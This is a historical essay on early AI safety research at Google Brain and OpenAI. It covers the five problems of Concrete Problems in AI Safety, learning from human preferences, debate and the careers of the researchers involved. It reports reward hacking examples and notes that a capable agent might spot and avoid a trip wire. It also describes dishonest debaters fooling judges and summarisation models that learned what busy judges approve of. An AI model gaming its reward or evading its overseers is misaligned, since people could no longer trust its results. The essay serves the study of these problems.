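Amodei and colleagues limited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted accidents by what went wrong in the design: the designer gave the system the wrong objective, chose the right objective but could not check often enough whether the system was meeting it, or chose the right objective but built a system that learns badly. The paper illustrates its five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

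| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out most of what people care about | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective is too expensive to do often | Throw out someone's phone with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot keep asking |
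| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The world differs from the training environment | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first problem is harder to solve than it looks. The designer could penalise the robot for changing the room, most simply by the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. But this penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing the room. If a worker puts a cup on a desk, the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the cup away.

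A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had followed a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, such as standing still. The worker would have put the cup there anyway, so it no longer counts. This penalty can still fail because doing nothing is sometimes harmful. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing.

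Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. It measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions can control the future state of its surroundings, which is a poor guide to harm. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit because it has two settings, while a harmless robot scores the maximum if someone nearby is writing down everything it does. Penalising empowerment could even lead an agent to smash a vase today so that it no longer has the option of smashing it tomorrow.

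None of these proposals was ready to use, but each suggested an experiment. To study side effects, a researcher could rearrange the vases in a simulated room in every episode and test whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to.

Reward hacking includes the wireheading that Hutter's students had studied, but the paper also described much more ordinary failures. If an office manager notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. In an older experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that kept time produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. These cases have little in common technically, but in all of them the system satisfies the stated objective and defeats its purpose. One proposed safeguard was a trip wire, a loophole that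 the designers deliberately leave open and monitor, but a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid exploiting it.

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps but is judged on all of them. A cleaning robot might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts their detailed verdict, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. The paper suggested testing the approach by having an agent learn Atari games from a few reward signals and the score shown on the screen. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Amodei told Wiblin that an agent took about 10 million steps to learn an Atari game, but a person had to give an opinion only a few thousand times.

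The last two problems were much older. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizeable existing literature on both, and when Leike and colleagues built their grid games in 2017, they credited safe exploration to a 2014 paper and distributional shift to a 2009 one. For these problems, the main change was that ongoing machine learning research now counted as safety research. This helped with staffing because people could contribute without changing their methods or first accepting an argument about superintelligence.

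### Problems with a small version and a large one

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on problems that already occur in weak systems and might become serious in powerful ones. Amodei illustrated distributional shift with Google's photo software, which had labelled a Black person as a gorilla after training on pictures in which most of the people were white. The same problem might affect a general AI that learned in a simulation and then had to act in the real world. Researchers can study these problems in current systems, measure whether a method helps, and update the method as systems improve.

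Google presented the paper in the same way. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five problems as minor today but important for future systems, and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper mentions superintelligent agents mainly to say that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking them.

Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Some who read the new research said that it was just machine learning and that they could not see its connection with general AI. Amodei accepted that they might be right, in which case he would have done some ordinary machine-learning research and safety would have to wait. But he thought the early start would be very valuable if he was right.

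That is a reasonable bet for someone who would otherwise be doing machine learning. It is less persuasive as advice to a mathematician at MIRI, who would be giving up work that might matter more. Amodei told the theorists that people easily fool themselves without experiments to correct them. He also conceded that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own that the list did not cover.

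Researchers still use the list's terms. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces safety with the same list and the robot example, now set in a household instead of an office.

### The six authors

The roster below treats Christiano as an arrival at OpenAI, despite his Berkeley affiliation on the paper.

| Author | Employer on the paper | Field of highest degree | Highest degree completed | Last post | Route of entry | Earlier safety publications |
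|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Physics | Doctorate | Baidu | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | None | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside collaborator | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Theoretical computer science (doctorate under way) | Unknown, below a doctorate | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Internship | Yes |
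| John Schulman | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Founder | Unknown |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the six authors, one had a doctorate on joining, two did not, and three are unknown, so the share with doctorates is between 17 and 67 per cent. Too many are unknown to conclude that this group had fewer doctorates than DeepMind's. The known backgrounds are more varied, however. Half of the people on the DeepMind list had worked on universal AI, while the three authors here whose training is known were a physicist, a theoretical computer scientist and a man with no degree.

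### Geoffrey Irving, from film studios to debate

Geoffrey Irving, who was not an author of the paper, was the next safety researcher to leave Brain for OpenAI. He had a Stanford doctorate in computer science, and LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists earlier work on computational physics and geometry at employers including Pixar and Weta Digital, with screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. At Brain he co-led a project that used neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. Wellfound's *Geoffrey Irving* gives his job at Google as software engineer, but that title alone would be misleading about his work.

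A theorem prover has to choose which known results to use next, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Irving's group had a network make that choice, while ordinary logic checked each step. Amodei mentioned this research to Wiblin in July 2017 as the work of "my friend, Geoffrey Irving", and thought that such a system might one day allow formal guarantees about its reasoning. He also said that a third safety researcher, whom he did not name, would join him and Christiano within weeks. This may well have been Irving, who arrived that summer.

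Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that when he arrived at OpenAI, Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language to break a hard question into easier ones. Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, had also tried to train a language model on human feedback, without success. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei at first studied such schemes through thought experiments and small mathematical models. They turned to real language models because the schemes required people and machines to talk problems through.

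In 2018 Irving published his best-known scheme, debate, in which two systems argue about the answer to a question and a person judges the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge can supervise more knowledgeable systems.

Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people instead of machines. Her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways the dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent all but one. The dishonest debater could still give a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, which sounded weak. Irving still had no good solution in 2026, long after he moved to DeepMind.

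### The moves, with dates

Ian Goodfellow moved from Google to OpenAI and then back to Google. He was known for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and he also studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. AppleInsider's *Apple exec who departed over office return policy joins up with Google* dates his two periods as a research scientist at Google to 2014–2015 and 2017–2019.

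| Person | Move | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Goodfellow | Google to OpenAI | After 2015, month unconfirmed | Dates of his Google posts in AppleInsider |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain to OpenAI | About July 2016 | His own account to Wiblin; announcement by OpenAI in August |
| Catherine Olsson | Into OpenAI for a limited period, then full time | By August 2016; full time by January 2017 | Announcements by OpenAI and Brockman |
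| Tom Brown | Into OpenAI; previously co-founder of Grouper, a start-up | Between August 2016 and January 2017 | Announcement by Brockman |
| Ian Goodfellow | OpenAI to Google Brain | End of February 2017 | His own statement; year also in AppleInsider |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain to OpenAI | Summer 2017 | His own account to 80,000 Hours |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain to OpenAI | After July 2017, date unconfirmed | Amodei still placed him at Brain when he spoke to Wiblin |

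Olsson and Brown also worked at Brain for a time after their first posts at OpenAI, but the dates are unconfirmed. Neither joined OpenAI directly from Brain, so they should not count among the people who left Brain for OpenAI in 2016.

### Why leave?

Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI for its talented researchers and because it was a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research. Later in the interview, he said that OpenAI and DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning and probably spent the most time thinking about general AI, while Brain was "more decentralized" and covered a wider range of topics.

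The difference in focus fits the paper Amodei had just written. Several of its problems arise mainly in agents that act and explore, and a group that trains such agents will meet them daily. An interest in general AI and reinforcement learning may explain why he wanted to leave Brain, but it does not explain why he chose OpenAI over DeepMind, which had the same focus, already had a safety group and belonged to Google.

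Personal ties may better explain the moves to OpenAI. When Amodei arrived, two of his five co-authors on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were already there, Schulman as a founder and Christiano as an intern. Irving later joined OpenAI while a friend was building up its safety team. This evidence is circumstantial, since Amodei praised his new colleagues in general but did not say that any of them had recruited him.

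OpenAI's safety team could explain Irving's move much more easily than Amodei's. A year after Amodei joined in 2016, the team was still only him and Christiano, so only the prospect of a team could have attracted him. Irving could join two people who were already working out the kind of scheme he wanted to study.

The main evidence that Brain's loose structure drove anyone away is Amodei's remark, which he made as an OpenAI employee in an interview where listeners were invited to apply there. He did not present it as a complaint. The same structure had allowed three people to write *Concrete Problems*, and Carlini later valued Brain for that freedom. A decentralised group is attractive to someone who wants to pursue a problem alone or with a few colleagues, but probably less attractive to someone who wants to hire a team.

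Goodfellow said he returned to Google because his research on adversarial examples and on protecting private data had him working mostly with people at the company. He said he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI and was proud of the work there.

### What stayed at Brain

After his return, Goodfellow led a research group on adversarial techniques. The basic attack uses the same mathematics as training, but it changes an image's pixels to increase the network's error instead of changing the network's weights to reduce it.

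Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 raises the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. That could easily reverse the classifier's decision, although a person would hardly notice the difference in the picture.

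Not everyone described this as safety work. RSA Conference's *Ian Goodfellow* describes Goodfellow's early research with colleagues at Google as work on the security and privacy of deep learning, and Carlini also described his own work as security and privacy research. Security researchers assume that someone is trying to break the system, whereas *Concrete Problems* was about accidents, which involve no attacker. It named security as a separate subject and expressed support for that work too.

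Research on adversarial examples overlaps with safety research when a network has learned to judge how well an agent is doing. The agent may come across inputs that the network rates far too highly, and training will push it towards them, so that the agent in effect becomes the attacker. Amodei and colleagues listed this among the causes of reward hacking, and in 2017 Amodei included adversarial examples among the safety problems that deserved more attention. Brain therefore kept a good deal of research that was useful for safety, done by people who mostly described it as security. Olah's work on understanding the insides of neural networks also continued there until he left.

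### Three departures

Three safety researchers, Amodei, Irving and Olah, moved or probably moved from Brain to OpenAI. They did not all leave at once, and people with no particular connection to safety also made the move. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* noted in 2016 that OpenAI had hired from Brain before, and named OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever. Yaroslav Bulatov, an engineer who had trained large networks at Brain, joined OpenAI a few months after Amodei.

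Brain also did not supply most of OpenAI's staff. The announcements of August 2016 and January 2017 name 20 new arrivals, not counting interns and people on limited terms. Only two of them, Amodei and Bulatov, have Brain listed as a former employer. Showing that interest in safety made people more likely to leave Brain would require knowing how many researchers there shared that interest and stayed, and nobody kept such a list. The nearest substitute is the paper's three Brain authors. Two went to OpenAI, so the departure rate was two in three if Mané stayed, but three people are too few to compare with the rest of Brain.

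## Building OpenAI's safety team: the hiring bar and the first engineers

A year after Dario Amodei left Google Brain, OpenAI's safety team still had only two members, Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that OpenAI had about 55 staff. Later in the interview he said three or four people were doing technical work on safety. He may have been counting Tom Brown, an engineer who had just published a safety paper with him and Christiano, and a third team member he expected to join within weeks.

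The third member was probably Geoffrey Irving, who came from Brain that summer. For most later members, only the latest possible start date is known. Daniel Ziegler had joined by late 2018, and Nisan Stiennon and Jeffrey Wu had joined by September 2019, when they published a paper with Ziegler, Irving and others. Irving also hired Beth Barnes, presumably before he left for DeepMind in 2019.

OpenAI was growing slowly on purpose. According to Amodei, it wanted to stay smaller than DeepMind and hire only the people it wanted most.

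### The hiring rule

Amodei wanted candidates with "an extremely strong background in machine learning" and a deep interest in safety. OpenAI did not lower its machine-learning standard for people who wanted to work on safety. He looked for people who had a broad view of where AI was heading and cared about building machines that do what humans want, not just about keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Their view could be completely different from his, and it did not have to involve general AI.

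He thought plenty of people were already passionate about safety and that strong machine-learning talent was the limiting factor. Eight months later Jan Leike described the shortage at DeepMind as one of people with both the training and the interest. The two accounts are compatible if most people who cared about safety could not yet do machine-learning research.

Amodei also thought the standard helped with safety itself, because in his experience people who understood machine learning more deeply tended to grasp safety problems better once they thought about them. He wanted even mathematicians who worked on safety without neural networks to learn machine learning, so that they could explain why they thought neural networks could not be made safe and what the alternative was. A sceptic could reply that this standard favours people who already believe in experiments on neural networks, and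 that a team of such people might be slow to notice if the approach was wrong.

Christiano was some protection against that, because he came from theoretical computer science and never lost his interest in theory. But he did have to learn the practical side, and in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he recalled that three to six months of teaching himself machine learning had helped him get started.

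The hiring bar did not require a particular degree. Amodei recommended a doctorate in machine learning, and OpenAI hired many people from doctoral programmes, partly because it knew the professors. It was especially keen to interview students who had been first author on impressive papers. But Amodei had trained in physics and had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29, and some of his colleagues came from neuroscience or mathematics. Others had left a doctorate after a year or two and joined through an internship. People with no degree had to show even more technical ability than other candidates. According to 80,000 Hours, Ziegler dropped out of a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford and got his job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparing for the interview.

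### A test to take at home

Amodei suggested that people test whether they were suited to the work by implementing a model from a recent paper and seeing how quickly they could get it to work and whether they enjoyed it. He thought this was a good proxy for how someone would do in graduate school and in the test OpenAI gave its applicants.

The test required no formal education. A 17-year-old could take it with a graphics card costing about $1,000, and Amodei had considered buying cards for teenagers who could not afford one. He advised beginners to start with a well-known algorithm, such as the one DeepMind used for Atari games, and to modify somebody else's code if they got stuck. He admitted that results can be difficult to reproduce partly because papers leave out much of what researchers tell each other.

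Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he would have answered this question differently, though he agreed with Amodei about almost everything else. He said that research combines having ideas, reading the literature, carrying out a project and presenting it. Reproducing a paper mainly tests the ability to carry out a project, and someone else has already chosen that project and shown that it can work.

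Amodei and Leike disagreed less than it seems, because they had different jobs in mind. Amodei said that getting models to work would take up more than half of a person's time. Leike, who could rely on DeepMind's engineers, said that a researcher had to be able to write code but might not end up writing much. A safety team of two had few people to hand the coding to, so Amodei had good reason to care about speed.

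Amodei also wanted originality. He warned that safety researchers had little earlier work to build on and would often have to define their own problems. But he didn't suggest a way for people to test their originality at home, and it is hard to think of a test that would give an answer in a few weeks.

### Learning a goal from people's choices

Brown had just published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) with Amodei and Christiano. Their three co-authors, Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. Amodei said he pursued the collaboration partly to make conflict between the two laboratories less likely.

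Reinforcement learning works well for chess because a short program can check who has won. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether an assistant has been helpful. Amodei explained that a simple rule leaves out most of what people want, while a rule detailed enough to include it would take a very long time to write and would probably contain mistakes. The method in the paper instead learns the reward from people's choices.

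Three things happen in parallel:

1. An agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random, and tries to increase a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices, and the agent then trains on the new predictions.

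The reward model gives a number $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ for each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ in a clip. To connect these numbers with a choice, the method adds them up over each clip and assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\right)}$$

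The superscripts show which clip an observation or action comes from. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2, the formula gives a probability of about 73 per cent that the person will choose clip 1. Equal totals give 50 per cent. Chess ratings use much the same formula to predict who will win a game.

Training changes the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. In the example, the error is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.3, if the person chooses clip 1, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.3, if they choose clip 2, so the second choice would lead to a larger correction. People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps a single odd choice from counting as strong evidence.

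The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, rather than random pairs. This was a reasonable way to save people's time, but it made the results worse on some tasks.

With 700 human judgements per task, simulated robots learned tasks such as walking and balancing almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took about 5,500 judgements each, and the results were mixed. The agents trained on human feedback never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout, but they did better on the driving game Enduro. An agent that moves at random in Enduro rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from, but people gave it credit for getting closer to the other cars.

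These comparisons showed that the method could recover a goal the researchers already had in code, but its main use was for goals that nobody knew how to write down. The best-known example is a simple simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. Leike pointed out that a person can judge a backflip without being able to do one. Amodei remembered the training as a few hundred judgements and about half an hour of clicking, while the paper reports 900 judgements in less than an hour.

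The method failed when people gave all their feedback at the beginning. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in the clips that people had judged. The reward model still gave confident predictions there, and the agent learned to pursue whatever the model overrated. In Pong, one agent learned to keep a rally going forever without trying to score. *Concrete Problems* describes this problem as distributional shift. Because of it, people had to keep judging clips while the agent trained. Leike thought that a detector for unfamiliar situations might help, but the team had not tried one.

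### Tom Brown and the need for engineers

An experiment like this needs a lot of software. The simulator, the agent and the reward model have to run together for hours, while a website shows clips to people and sends back their answers. If the agent learns nothing, the idea may be wrong, or any of these parts may have a bug.

Amodei had recently seen what could go wrong in OpenAI's Universe project, which connected agents to thousands of browser games. He had hoped to train an agent on one racing game and study how it misbehaved in another. But each copy of the learning program ran at its own pace, and the team worked out only later why this was so hard to combine with machine learning. By July 2017 OpenAI was scaling the project back and building a replacement in which everything ran in step.

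Brown had the right background for such problems. OpenAI's announcement of his arrival, which Brockman wrote with Jie Tang and Jack Clark, described him as the co-founder and chief technology officer of Grouper, where he wrote algorithms that used Facebook data to match people who might like to meet. Before that he studied computational cognitive science at MIT and built early versions of the main server at MoPub, a mobile advertising company, but his entry in the announcement did not mention neural networks or safety.

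Within about a year of joining, he had co-authored the 2017 paper. That August he released RL-Teacher, a public version of the system, with a reward model, an example agent and a web application for collecting people's judgements, which is the kind of software a start-up's chief technology officer knows how to build.

Brown did not formally have to meet Amodei's rule, because OpenAI had hired him before Amodei stated it. The company seems to have wanted him as a general engineer, and he then moved into safety work internally. The rule is therefore a good guide to whom Amodei wanted on his team, but it does not cover everyone who did the team's work.

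Brown then spent time at Google Brain. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which he wrote with Dan Mané and others, showed that a printed sticker placed beside a banana could make a network identify the picture as a toaster. He returned to OpenAI, worked on the 2019 paper described below, and was the first author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. He later co-founded Anthropic.

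### From video clips to text

In 2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried and failed to train a language model on human feedback, but the team still thought language was the right thing to work on next. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 he promised Amodei a document arguing that language was enough to reach general AI, and that he wrote it in early 2019. By then OpenAI had a much better language model, GPT-2.

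*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. People picked the best of four outputs, and the reward model learned from their choices using the 2017 formula, extended to four options.

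Text brought a further difficulty. A language model can produce an enormous variety of strings, and the reward model will overrate some that are nonsense. The researchers therefore trained the language model on a reward with a penalty for moving away from ordinary GPT-2:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $r$ is the reward model's score. The probability of the output is $\rho$ under the original model and $\pi$ under the model in training. If training has made an output eight times as likely, the penalty is $\beta\ln 8$, or about $2.1\beta$. The researchers set $\beta$, which determines how much extra reward is needed to offset the penalty.

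On the style tasks, after about 5,000 judgements, people preferred the new model's continuations to GPT-2's more than 80% of the time. The summaries took 60,000 judgements, and their results were harder to interpret. The models learned to skip the introduction and copy whole sentences from the text. The judges liked the results, but copied sentences are also easy to check, so the models may have learned what busy people tend to approve of rather than how to write a good summary.

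The project also showed how much a small coding error could matter. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model tried to produce what people liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the error also reversed the penalty, which kept the text fluent. The instructions had told people to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished.

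The team learned from these problems. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), it collected judgements in large batches instead of continuously, which had made the software complicated. It also worked much more closely with the people it paid to judge the summaries, who agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. That is about as much agreement as anyone could expect, although it also shows that the task has no single right answer.

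This time people compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and the team collected about 65,000 comparisons. They used this feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. People preferred its summaries to those written by the posters in 61 per cent of comparisons, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

The experiment also showed how the method breaks down. As the researchers weakened the penalty and let the model optimize harder for the learned reward, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, even though the reward model's score kept rising. Reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion weights took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for most of a year, so there was much less room for careless mistakes than in training a model to play Pong.

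### The eight authors of the 2019 paper

The table gives each author's background on joining OpenAI.

| Author | Field of highest degree | Highest degree completed | Last post | Route of entry | Earlier safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ziegler | Machine learning (doctorate abandoned) | Unknown, below a doctorate | Doctoral student, Stanford | Direct hire | Unknown |
| Nisan Stiennon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
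| Jeffrey Wu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tom Brown | Computational cognitive science | Unknown | Co-founder, Grouper | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alec Radford | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei | Physics | Doctorate | Google Brain | Unknown | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Theoretical computer science (doctorate under way) | Unknown, below a doctorate | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Internship | Yes |
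| Geoffrey Irving | Computer science | Doctorate | Google Brain | Unknown | Unknown |

Two of the eight had doctorates when they joined, two did not, and four are unknown, so the share with doctorates is between 25 and 75 per cent. Brown, one of the four, probably had none, because the announcement that introduced him mentioned other people's doctorates but not his. If so, the upper limit falls to 63 per cent. For DeepMind's grid-world paper, the share of authors with doctorates was between 50 and 88 per cent. The ranges overlap, so OpenAI's team may have had as high a share, but it certainly included people whom DeepMind would have considered for an engineer's job.

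*Concrete Problems* came out shortly before Amodei moved to OpenAI, so this time it counts as an earlier publication for him. Only he and Christiano definitely had an earlier publication. None of the five people whose fields are known had a background in universal AI.

### The call for social scientists

By April 2019, the safety team had divided into four groups, which Irving (2019) listed in a set of slides, *Safety at OpenAI*, as Reflection, Clarity, Robustness and Foresight. Clarity tried to interpret what neural networks were computing, Robustness studied what could go wrong even with the right objective, and Foresight measured how networks improved with size. Reflection, which Irving led according to LawZero, worked on learning from human feedback, aiming for the answers people would endorse after thinking a question through.

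Irving did not expect simple feedback to be enough for very capable systems. People can judge a backflip or a short summary, but they cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. He proposed having AI systems help with the judging, for example through debate, the scheme he had published in 2018. But a person still decides which side wins a debate, so the scheme depends on how well people reason.

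*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made this argument. Amanda Askell was a philosopher who worked on policy at OpenAI. She and Irving pointed out that people have biases, hold inconsistent beliefs and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. Whether a training method can cope with this is partly a question about psychology, and machine-learning researchers rarely know how to run a good experiment on people. Because language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed having people play every part, including the models'.

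In a typical experiment, two experts in a subject would debate a question before a judge who knew little about it. One expert would argue for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the researchers would measure how often the judge chose the true answer. They could then change the rules, or test whether some people judged better than others and whether training helped.

Irving's slides described a way to measure how much room for error a debate had. Researchers would choose a subject in which they knew the truth and reward a successful lie more than a successful honest argument. They would keep raising the reward for lying until honest arguments stopped winning. A higher reward at that point would mean more room for error.

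He wanted to know this because he suspected that debate might keep much more capable systems honest, but only if the judge's reasoning ability and morality were above a certain threshold. Otherwise, it would achieve nothing or end in disaster. He called this mostly an educated guess, which Christiano shared, and worried that humans were only just above the threshold. One of his reasons was that life evolved slowly for about four billion years and then humans took over the world in roughly 70,000, perhaps because they had only just crossed a threshold in reasoning. This is weak evidence at best, since the ability to build a civilisation may have little to do with the ability to judge a debate between machines.

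Human debaters are also an imperfect substitute for machines, because the outcome of a debate can depend on the debaters' ability as well as on the arguments available to them. Irving illustrated this with an example in which Alice claims there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is strong evidence for her claim only if he is very good at finding things. An experiment with human debaters could therefore expose a bad set of rules, but success would not guarantee that the same rules worked for a much more capable system.

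The essay said OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time, and in April Irving's slides said it was actively trying to. It is unclear whether it succeeded. Barnes's debates between people were this kind of experiment, but Irving has not described her as a social scientist. Irving left for DeepMind that year, which probably did not help recruitment. Later, at DeepMind, he wrote in a forum comment that he was working with social scientists on governance, ethics and psychology, so his idea may have had more effect there than at OpenAI.

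### Christiano's departure and Leike's arrival

By his own account, Christiano took over management of OpenAI's alignment team only when Irving left. He had finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and Filan (2021) introduced him as someone who eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation said he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which is a fair description of his influence, though he managed the team for only part of that time.

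Christiano left OpenAI around the time of the other departures in late 2020 and early 2021, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He explained in 2021 that he had always expected to return to more theoretical work, for which OpenAI was not the best place. The other departures also took away many of the colleagues he liked to talk to.

Christiano had stayed as long as he did because he wanted OpenAI to have a strong team that applied the best available methods to its latest models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would be fairly easy and that people would still fail at it by doing a poor job under pressure. A team with practical experience would make that less likely. If the problem was hard and needed new ideas, somebody would still have to test and apply them.

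The team survived his departure, and Leike took it over. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on learning from human feedback (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), and he had written the 2017 paper with Christiano, Brown and Amodei. 80,000 Hours lists him as head of alignment from 2021. By then both members of the original team had left, as had Irving and Brown, so at least half of the people who wrote the 2019 paper were gone before he started. But according to Christiano, by the end of April 2021 some other groups at OpenAI were doing similar work alongside Leike's team.

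## Bringing in physicists: scaling research at OpenAI

Physicists led OpenAI's best-known research on how neural networks improve with size, which was the focus of its Foresight group. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish ran the project, Dario Amodei guided it, and Tom Henighan did some of the experiments. They found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, and this finding helped lead to GPT-3. People concerned with AI safety still disagree about whether the work reduced or increased the risk from AI.

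### Where the four came from

Amodei did his doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He modeled the brain with statistical physics, which explains how large collections of particles behave, and then used techniques from physics and electronics to take measurements that could test the models. He told Wiblin that he had wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain. But by the time he finished a short postdoc, AI had improved so much that building parts of an intelligent system seemed a better approach than "studying the messiness of the brain".

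Kaplan was much further into a career in physics. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, he spent 15 years as an academic theoretical physicist. His Harvard thesis was on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity in a region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. By 2016 he was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* dates his arrival at OpenAI to 2019, but McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei's *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) already lists him under both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI. So he was working with OpenAI by December 2018, perhaps part time, and he kept his university post.

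McCandlish entered Stanford's doctoral programme in 2012. In *Samuel Russel McCandlish*, a profile for the US Department of Energy from that year, he listed string theory, gravity and the early expansion of the universe among his main interests. The Org's *Sam McCandlish* lists quantum gravity among his research subjects at Stanford and includes a postdoctoral post at Boston University. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish* places him at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. He worked on the 2018 paper as an OpenAI Fellow, joined the safety team and built a group to study the science and scaling of machine learning.

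Henighan also had a physics doctorate from Stanford. Between physics and OpenAI, he worked as a machine-learning engineer at Beehive AI, according to his homepage, *Tom Henighan*. He had joined OpenAI by January 2020.

### Recruiting through friends

Kaplan had thought about how to get physicists into AI before he made the move himself. In May 2016 he discussed it with Holden Karnofsky, head of Open Philanthropy, who was particularly interested in research on the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), Kaplan thought undergraduates and new graduate students would be the most willing to switch, though it was harder to tell which of them were talented. Physicists who left usually wanted better pay than a postdoc's, more practical work or a clearer way to do good. He thought it would be hard to convince them that research on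 AI risk would do much good. They might also wonder why anyone was recruiting physicists rather than computer scientists.

They discussed a two-day conference, fellowships and a summer programme. But Kaplan had the impression that physicists often found jobs elsewhere through people they knew. He expected a company wanting physicists to hire a few graduate students or recent postdocs and then find more through their contacts.

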